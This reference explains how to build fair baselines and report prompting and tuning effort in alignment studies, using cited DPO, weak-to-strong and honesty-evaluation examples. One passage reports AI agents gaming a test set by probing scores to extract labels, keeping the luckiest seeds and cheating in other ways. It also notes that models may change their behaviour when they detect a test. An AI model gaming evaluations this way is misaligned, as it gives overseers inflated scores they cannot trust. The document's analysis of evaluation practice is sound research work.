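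In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would beat the worst in about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was smaller, at 176 points, or a win probability of 73.3%. The worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO.

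Reusing the best settings from another experiment can be as bad as choosing the worst combination tested. Mahadik and colleagues score each combination from 0, the best tested, to 1, the worst. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's best settings scored 1.00 on the 4-billion-parameter model. Moving the best settings from one preference dataset to another also scored 1.00 on the two largest models. A DPO baseline run with "standard settings from earlier work" may therefore be using some of the worst settings for its model and data.

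Tuning can be done without a full training run for every combination. After about 30% of training, the ranking of combinations correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, and on the 4-billion-parameter model, the combination leading at that point also finished first. In simulations based on the recorded runs, several adaptive search methods beat random search under the larger of two budgets. None did detectably better under the smaller budget, which usually ran out before they could use their earlier results.

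The measure used to choose settings also matters. Picking the combination with the lowest loss on held-out preference data, a common shortcut, led to mediocre settings that fell short of the best by 0.50 to 0.62 on average. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate that did best in chat was a fifth of the one that did best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Two sides with equal budgets can still get unequal help if they tune for different measures. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance accounts for some of the differences.

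### Random choice as a baseline

Some methods try to make better use of a fixed number of labels by choosing what to label, and the natural baseline for them is choosing at random. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, made this comparison in April with online DPO, in which a judge labels pairs of the model's own answers during training. Their active method chose requests where the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large estimated difference in quality. The baseline picked pairs at random and got the same number of labels.

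With the same number of labels, the active method and random choice were roughly tied on win rate, and the active method had no consistent advantage with any of the judges, which ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Choosing the pairs also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long, so random choice would probably have been well ahead if both methods had been given the same amount of time.

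Active choice had one real benefit that a win rate alone would not have shown. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, some of the runs that used random choice collapsed. With two of the judges, random choice lowered scores on general benchmarks by averages of 9.6 and 12.4 points, with enormous variation between runs, while active choice left them almost unchanged. Someone who can do only one run might gladly choose the active method for that protection. The benefit was much smaller on the two stronger models in the same test, and Oh and colleagues tried only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

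### Seven days against 800 hours

Equal effort is even harder to define when AI agents do the tuning. In Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled data for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer, and the aim was to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

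- training on all the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- training on labels derived from the student's own predictions
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher

They also tested the student with a zero-shot prompt and no training. The best PGR they achieved on the chat task was 0.23. Wen and colleagues then had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the problem. After five days and 800 total hours of work, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

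The prompted baseline is a strength of the study because it tests whether training was necessary. Anthropic had optimised the prompt heavily, but for its own base models rather than for the student, a Qwen model. The sentence about Python that helped one Qwen model and hurt another shows how badly a good prompt can transfer. A prompt optimised for the student might have scored higher, though probably not close to 0.97.

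The two sides' efforts were far from equal in hours. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones. In money the gap was probably smaller, since $18,000 does not pay for many weeks of an expert's time. The study shows convincingly that this much automated search can beat a week of expert tuning, but not that 0.23 is the most the older methods can achieve. (The human ideas in the August 2026 study had even less of a chance.)

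The agents could also submit predictions for scoring on the test set as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made it a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the luckiest score and used that model to train the next. Agents also extracted test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team disqualified entries that cheated in other ways, such as running code to check whether it was correct. But disqualifying those entries does not remove the luck that comes from many honest submissions. A limit on submissions would not have helped much either, since it suppressed these tricks only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

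Results on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in checking code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. Another leading method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results on code worse. The researchers allowed some retuning for each task but no changes to the methods. The best method's advantage was evidently not just luck on the chat test, but its size varied a lot between tasks.

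The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it had reached a PGR of 0.78, not 0.97. The method depends on the untrained model's preferences between two answers, and in this test those preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

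Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the preferences properly, because they only compared the probabilities of the single tokens "A" and "B", without letting the model reason first or trying other ways of scoring. They may well be right, in which case the test understated what the method can do. But a week of tuning may also have missed something simple in the human-tuned baselines. Researchers are naturally less likely to look for a mistake when a baseline fails than when a promising new method does.

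### Luck in the best of many prompts

More tuning for the starting model makes the comparison more demanding, but it can also make the comparison wrong. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model's true accuracy is 50%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points

A single prompt's score is as likely to be too high as too low, but if an analyst tries several equally good prompts and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average excess is 1.54 standard errors for ten prompts and 2.51 for 100. These multipliers are the expected maximums of ten and 100 draws from a standard normal distribution.

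| Prompts tried | Average excess, 200 questions | Average excess, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

Suppose training raises true accuracy from 50% to 60%. If researchers try ten equally good prompts on the starting model and keep the one that scores best on the 200 test questions, but try only one on the trained model, the 10-point gain will look like 4.6 points on average. With 100 prompts, it will look like 1.1 points, and a reader might conclude that training was pointless. Luck inflates the gain if the researchers instead pick the best of ten training runs and test the starting model once. If they pick the best of ten for both models, most of the luck cancels out.

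These figures are upper estimates, because prompts tested on the same questions do not have independent errors. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, every prompt's score rises, which doesn't affect which prompt wins. Only errors that differ between prompts can produce a lucky winner. If the errors of every pair of prompts have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to 2.7 points for ten prompts and 4.4 for 100. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains mathematically why similar models overfit a shared test less, even when researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Two rewordings of one instruction will probably have highly correlated errors, but an instruction and a set of 20 worked examples may not.

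Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on leaderboards by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, the top two of 173 entries had tied at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. If the 13 entries in the leading group were equally good and had independent errors, the excess would be about three points, but overlapping errors and real differences in ability both reduce it. Even 0.9 points matters on that leaderboard, where the top score rose 13 times in 2025 and seven of the rises were smaller than that.

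The reliable way to avoid an inflated score is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, as Casademunt and colleagues did. With a small selection set, the chosen prompt may still be mediocre. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the inflation that occurs without this separation when a system repeatedly chooses its own improvements. After 19 rounds, gains measured on the selection questions were too high by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest set of questions and 1.8 with the largest.

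In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose estimating how well the whole tuning procedure would do on fresh questions, using whatever prompt a search with a given budget returns, instead of reporting the winning prompt's score. Equal budgets then have a clear meaning, because each side's score describes what that amount of searching can be expected to achieve. In their tests on 11 open models, correcting for selection sometimes changed whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

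### Labels spent on choosing the prompt

Using separate questions for selection solves the problem of luck, but those questions need labels too. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many demonstrations of few-shot prompting had used far more labels than they seemed to. A prompt might contain five examples, but researchers had often chosen it by comparing many prompts on a large labelled set. A user with only five labelled examples could not have done that, and anyone who had the larger set could have trained a model on it. Perez and colleagues therefore proposed comparing such a prompt with a model trained on the same total number of labels, including those used for selection. They use the term "true few-shot learning" for choosing the prompt with only the few examples themselves.

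They tested how well that works with nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The models had to complete 41 kinds of facts, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. One way of choosing a prompt was cross-validation, in which the model is given four of the five examples and predicts the fifth, and each example is left out in turn. Prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than those chosen with extra labels. They beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time for most model sizes, and about a quarter of the time they were worse by around 13 points.

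Current models follow instructions much better than these did, so the size of the penalty may be different now. The principle matters for any alignment method that is supposed to work without labels. If researchers used 500 golden labels to choose its prompted baseline, the baseline had an advantage that the method lacked, and the comparison understates the gain. The method has also used labels if researchers stop training when accuracy on golden labels peaks, or pick the learning rate that gives the highest accuracy on them. Perez and colleagues found that ADAPET, a few-shot method that updates the weights, lost between 2% and 10% across eight tasks when it had to choose its settings without extra labels.

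The objection is weaker against an instruction that somebody writes once without looking at any labels, such as a request to answer honestly. A baseline that includes this request needs no correction. Whether a more heavily tuned prompt is fair depends on who will use the model. A company with thousands of labelled conversations can use them to choose its prompt, so for that company the fair comparison is between the tuned prompt and a model trained on the same conversations.

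### The trained model needs its own best prompt

The trained model can also receive a prompt that suits it badly, though critics of weak baselines usually concentrate on the starting model. This happened in Munjal and colleagues' mathematics tests when the prompt contained no worked examples. If a researcher optimises a prompt for the starting model and reuses it for the trained one, both models get the same wording, but only the starting model has had a prompt tuned for it. The comparison then understates the gain if the trained model would do better with different wording.

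The choice of prompt can still matter after training, as experiments with GPT-3.5 and chess showed in 2024. The researchers asked the model for the next move in a partly finished game. Some prompts gave the whole game so far as one block of standard chess notation, while others split the moves between the user's messages and the assistant's. Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% to a little over 25%, depending on the prompt.

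The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model with each prompt. The copies that saw the game as one block became very similar, so training removed the effect of small wording changes. Even after training, the copies that saw alternating messages made more illegal moves than the others. Someone who tried only the alternating format would have underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve. No chat version, fine-tuned or not, was as reliable as a related model designed to continue plain text, which made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of positions.

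Chess may be an unusual case, since GPT-3.5 is an old model and had probably seen an enormous number of games in the standard notation. Longer training might also have closed the gap. But an alignment method could have the same problem if, for example, its training data puts a whole conversation into one message and the test presents it turn by turn. The training format is therefore part of the trained model's tuning budget, and trying a second format requires another training run.

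A fair search would try several prompts on each model separately, including the one used in training and the one that works best for the starting model. The search is worth doing even though the trained model may gain less from it than the starting model, because that difference is part of what the comparison should measure.

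## How to report elicitation effort

Readers can judge a baseline only if the paper describes the search for its settings, and few papers do. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best-performing settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Of the papers that were available in full and tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% disclosed whether it was on.

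### What to publish

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and who ran it | Providers may compress a model's weights or shorten the text it can read |
| The full text each model received, including anything the chat template added | A template can insert a system prompt that nobody chose |
| Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, output limit and answers per question | A model that runs out of space loses points for reasons unrelated to honesty |
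| The scoring program or the judge's instructions, with the rates of unreadable answers and refusals | A gain may come from tidier formatting or from refusing more often |
| The prompts and settings tried on each model, who wrote them, how long it took and which questions they looked at | The best of fifty prompts is a different baseline from the first of one |
| Labels used in training, in worked examples and in choosing between prompts | A fair comparison counts all three for both models |
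| Which scores decided the winner and which came from unused questions | Scores that decide a winner are usually too high |

A report needs to include the exact text of the prompt, not just a description such as "a standard honesty prompt". Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, cites a 2023 study in which small changes in formatting changed some open models' scores by up to 76 points. Current models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but saving the exact text is easy.

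At the end of their audit of reinforcement learning papers, Chandak and colleagues also asked for the trained weights and the model's answer to every test question. A reader can use the answers to try a different scoring program without running either model, as Lyu did. The weights, which the auditors lacked, let a reader give the trained model a better test as well.

### The effort curve

Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting the best score a researcher should expect against the number of settings tried, to show how much a result depends on the amount of tuning. They proposed this for training settings, but the method works for prompts too.

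Sort the B observed scores from the lowest, v1, to the highest, vB, and imagine drawing k of them at random, with repeats allowed. The best draw is no higher than vj only if all k draws are no higher than vj, which has probability (j/B)^k. Subtracting the same probability for the next score down gives the chance that vj is the best, so

expected best of k = Σ vj × [(j/B)^k − ((j−1)/B)^k]

Suppose five prompts give a starting model honesty scores of 40, 45, 50, 60 and 70. With k = 1, each score has a weight of 0.2, and the result is the average, 53. With k = 2, the weights are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the expected best score is 59.

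Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this formula gives results that are too low on average, because some of the draws repeat a prompt already tried. Their alternative draws without repeats:

expected best of k = Σ vj × C(j−1, k−1) / C(B, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Five prompts make ten pairs. The better score is 70 in four of the pairs, 60 in three, 50 in two and 45 in one, so the expected best score from two prompts is 60.5.

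Now suppose training has made the model less sensitive to wording, and the trained model scores 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 with the same prompts.

| Prompts tried | Starting model, with repeats | Trained model, with repeats | Starting model, no repeats | Trained model, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
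| 4 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 64.0 |

The trained model is better for someone who will try one or two prompts, and the starting model is better for someone who will try four or five. Reporting only the best scores would show a 6-point loss from training, while reporting only the averages would show a 9-point gain. At three prompts, the two formulas give different winners. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real tuning results for two text classifiers. With 25 observed scores for each, the formula with repeats rated the wrong classifier higher on average once the budget reached 20.

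Curves from real experiments also cross. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two sentiment classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score up to about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher one after that. In another experiment, they plotted performance against time for three ways of representing words. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours, adding a pretrained language model with frozen weights was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model was best at around ten days.

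Readers can also use the curves to detect effort that a paper left out. A well-known question-answering model needed 55 random trials, or 18 days on one GPU, before its expected score reached the published one. Dodge and colleagues suspect that its developers combined good intuition with a lot of tuning but didn't report either.

Five scores are far too few to estimate such a curve well. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same tuning data and got contradictory answers about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. They developed confidence bands for the whole curve and a tentative rule for comparing two methods. Over a substantial part of the range, the evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands do not overlap. Under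 a simpler and more cautious bound, at 80% confidence, the estimated share of prompts that score below any given level could be off by up to 48 percentage points with five prompts and 15 points with 48 prompts. A study with five prompts should publish all five scores and present the curve as a description of those prompts only.

Both formulas also assume that prompts are drawn at random. If someone reads the model's mistakes and rewrites the prompt after each attempt, the later prompts are meant to be better, and shuffling them misrepresents the search. A plot of the best score so far against hours worked, with the prompts in the order they were tried, is then more informative. Whichever curve a paper shows, its scores come from questions used for tuning, so the winning prompt still needs to be scored on new questions.

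### Existing proposals

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for papers on reinforcement learning. Under this standard, researchers give the trained model and the comparison model the same number of attempts at each question and plot accuracy against that number, with at least three random seeds. They also report how often each model declined to answer and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. If a judge model does the scoring, they repeat it with different instructions. They also check whether the model has memorised the test and include at least one test that shows no sign of memorisation.

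Most of this standard would suit a study of honesty. But the plot covers repeated attempts with one prompt, and the standard does not require researchers to count the prompts they tried, so a paper could meet it with a baseline prompt that took a minute to write.

Guidance for testing dangerous capabilities deals with the search more directly. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaking test data, and its researchers share both negative and positive results internally. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that includes the UK and the US, published more detailed advice in *Best Practice* (2026). It builds on a US draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for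 comment until the end of March.

The Network advises testers to record every change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect, and to keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. Following the UK institute, it also recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five questions for trying things out and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

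METR, which tests AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, has guidelines on when testers can stop trying to improve a model's performance (METR, 2024). Testers work on a development set and sort the model's failures by cause. They fix all the "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions, and try to fix the other major types. They can stop after dealing with the five most important causes, even if new ones keep appearing. After the final test, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to disprove this.

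METR called these resources a "beta" and had not yet run a full evaluation using the method when it published the guidelines. Still, it suggested that the elicitation advice could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

### From dangerous capabilities to alignment gains

If testers do too little to bring out a dangerous capability, they underestimate the risk, so guidance of this kind mostly pushes them to do more. But an alignment gain is a difference between two scores, so researchers have to apply any fix to both models. If they raise the output limit because the trained model's answers are being cut off, they should also rerun the starting model with the new limit.

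Some of METR's repairs would also remove the behaviour that an alignment study is meant to measure. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures, since a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Testers may fix such a failure or count the attempt as a success. That makes sense when the question is whether a model could help with an attack, but refusals are the result of interest in a study of refusal training, as are a model's admissions that it doesn't know in an honesty test. The Network's guidance excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, so researchers who apply its advice to honesty are extending it.

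The best score is also less informative about a tendency than about a capability. One prompt that brings out a dangerous skill is enough to show that the skill exists, but a model that is honest with one prompt in five may be dishonest with the other four. The expected best is relevant for a developer who can choose the prompt and keep it in place. The average is more relevant when customers write their own prompts, and the expected worst is more relevant when users are hostile. Reversing the order of the scores in either formula gives the expected worst. In the five-prompt example, the starting model scores higher if a developer tries enough prompts and keeps the best one. But the worse of two prompts chosen at random scores 45.5 on average for the starting model and 61.0 for the trained one, so the starting model does much worse if a hostile user picks the prompt.

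For an alignment paper, the most useful adaptation of METR's declaration would be "we know of no easy way to raise the starting model's score", because the researchers have an interest in not finding one. This statement would describe their search, not the limit of what the model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have sometimes found ways to bring out a model's hidden capabilities long after its release.

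### An example report

The following example reports an invented study and uses the four honesty scores from the start of this reference. Researchers fine-tune a chat model on 5,000 examples of honest answers. Their test has 600 situations in which the model has a reason to mislead someone. They use 200 for tuning and 400 for the final scores. Both models run at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 1,000 tokens and one answer per situation. The default prompt contains only the situation, and the template adds no system prompt. Each score is the percentage of honest answers, with a 95% confidence interval.

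| | Default prompt | Best prompt found |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 (35–45) | 60 (55–65) |
| Trained model | 70 (66–74) | 75 (71–79) |

The effort log reads:

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 12, of which 4 responded to this model's mistakes | 12, of which 4 responded to this model's mistakes |
| Who wrote them | Two members of the team, in 6 hours | The same two people, in 6 hours |
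| Labels used to choose the prompt | 200 | The same 200 |
| Winning prompt | An instruction and four examples from the training data | A one-sentence instruction |
| Score when chosen, and final score | 64, 60 | 77, 75 |
| Answers cut off or unreadable | 1% | 1% |
| Refusals | 6% | 8% |
| Training | None | 5,000 labelled examples, six trial runs, 50 hours of staff time |

The researchers chose the training run before seeing any final scores. Two repeats with other random seeds scored 73 and 76 with the same prompt. The intervals in the table reflect only the limited number of questions, so the repeats give some indication of how much scores vary between training runs.

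From these numbers, the researchers can conclude: "With 12 prompts tried on each model and the best one chosen on separate questions, fine-tuning raised honesty on this test from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15 points (95% interval 9 to 21)." They can add that the trained model without a special prompt beat the starting model with its best prompt by 10 points (3 to 17). Both intervals treat the two models' answers as independent. Pairing the answers to each question would usually narrow them.

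Readers can also use the log to see which claims the study doesn't support. Both models got equal prompting effort, but training took another 50 hours and 5,000 labels, and nobody tried using those to improve the prompts. The study therefore cannot show that honesty required fine-tuning. It also cannot support claims about long conversations or users who push the model to lie, because nobody tested either model under those conditions.

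The study keeps two thirds of its questions for the final scores, many more than under the Network's rule of thumb. If it had kept a quarter, the final test would have had 150 questions, and the interval for the 10-point difference would have run from about −1 to 21. A comparison between two models needs more final questions than a rough estimate of one model's ability does, because both scores contribute error to the difference.

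### Costs and objections

Small teams can't keep searching for better prompts, but a report of a short search is still useful. Dodge and colleagues stress that they are asking people to report the experiments they have already run, not to run more. In the invented study, trying all the prompts took 4,800 answers, which probably required little compute compared with six training runs. Tu and colleagues accept that the repeated runs and plots in their standard make evaluation more expensive. A team that can't meet the whole standard should at least publish the exact prompts and the number it tried, which takes a few lines.

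A team with time for only one thorough prompt search should run it on the starting model. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, giving the first method more would not change the result. So if a trained model tested with one prompt beats a starting model tested with 12, it is safe to conclude that the trained model is better, although the measured gain is probably too small. If the trained model had 12 prompts and the starting model had one, a win could come from the training or from the extra prompts. When only the starting model gets the thorough search, a loss for the trained model is hard to interpret, because it could be due to having fewer prompts.

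Staff effort is hard to measure. Someone who has worked with a family of models for years may write a better prompt in five minutes than a newcomer writes in a day, and the log would show only the five minutes. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much past experience shapes the settings people try first. Hours are still worth recording, but equal hours don't prove equal effort. Researchers who need a stricter match could have a language model write the prompts for both sides, with the same instructions and the same number of attempts. This makes the effort countable, though the language model may be better at prompting one side than the other.

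A log can also make a poor search look thorough, because twelve rewordings of one bad instruction count as twelve prompts. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge a similar limit to their audit, in which they could check whether a paper described its prompting but not whether the prompts were good. Publishing the prompts lets readers judge them and try better ones.

Registering the plan before running the test can also discourage selective reporting. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for doing this with AI evaluations. Researchers may depart from the plan but must document and justify the change. For a baseline, the plan could fix the number of prompts and the rule for choosing among them. A registered plan could still specify a single careless prompt, but registration would let reviewers object before the results are in.

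If researchers publish everything, the material may end up in the training data of later models, which might then do well by remembering the answers. This risk comes mainly from the questions and model answers, not from a general instruction to be honest. Researchers can publish all their instructions and settings but keep some of the questions private and share them with other teams on request, although this slows independent checks. The Network also warns that models may change their behaviour when something in the input suggests a test. A widely copied honesty prompt could become such a signal, which is a reason to include some new wordings in each study.

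The costs have to be weighed against how often baselines are weak, a problem that also occurs outside language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of them understated the standard methods' performance.

### Wording claims by strength

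| Wording | What the study needs |
|---|---|
| "Beats the default baseline" | Both models ran with the same standard prompt and settings, and the paper gives the exact text |
| "Beats a prompted baseline" | The starting model had a prompt meant to bring out the behaviour, and the paper gives the number of prompts tried and a score on fresh questions |
| "Beats a prompted baseline at matched effort" | Both models also had the same number of prompts, labels and hours, or the paper names the one that was equal |
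| "Beats a prompted baseline at matched effort and under changed conditions" | Both models, with their prompts still in place, also faced conditions that nobody had tuned for, and the gain remained |

Each claim should name the test behind it. A claim that a model is "more robust" should also name the conditions, such as long conversations, a new subject or users who argue for a lie, because a model can stay honest with hostile users and still become dishonest in a long conversation.

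A study can meet part of a stronger standard without meeting the ones before it. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on hidden benchmarks and in simulated conversations but never gave the untrained model a helpful prompt. An accurate description of their result would be "beats the default baseline, including on a benchmark not used in the search". The invented honesty study supports "beats a prompted baseline at matched prompting effort". This description specifies "prompting" effort because the baseline received nothing comparable to the training.

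Critics who claim that a gain disappears against a better prompt have also searched for prompts, so they need to report how many they tried, which questions they used to choose among them, and how the trained model scores after an equal search.
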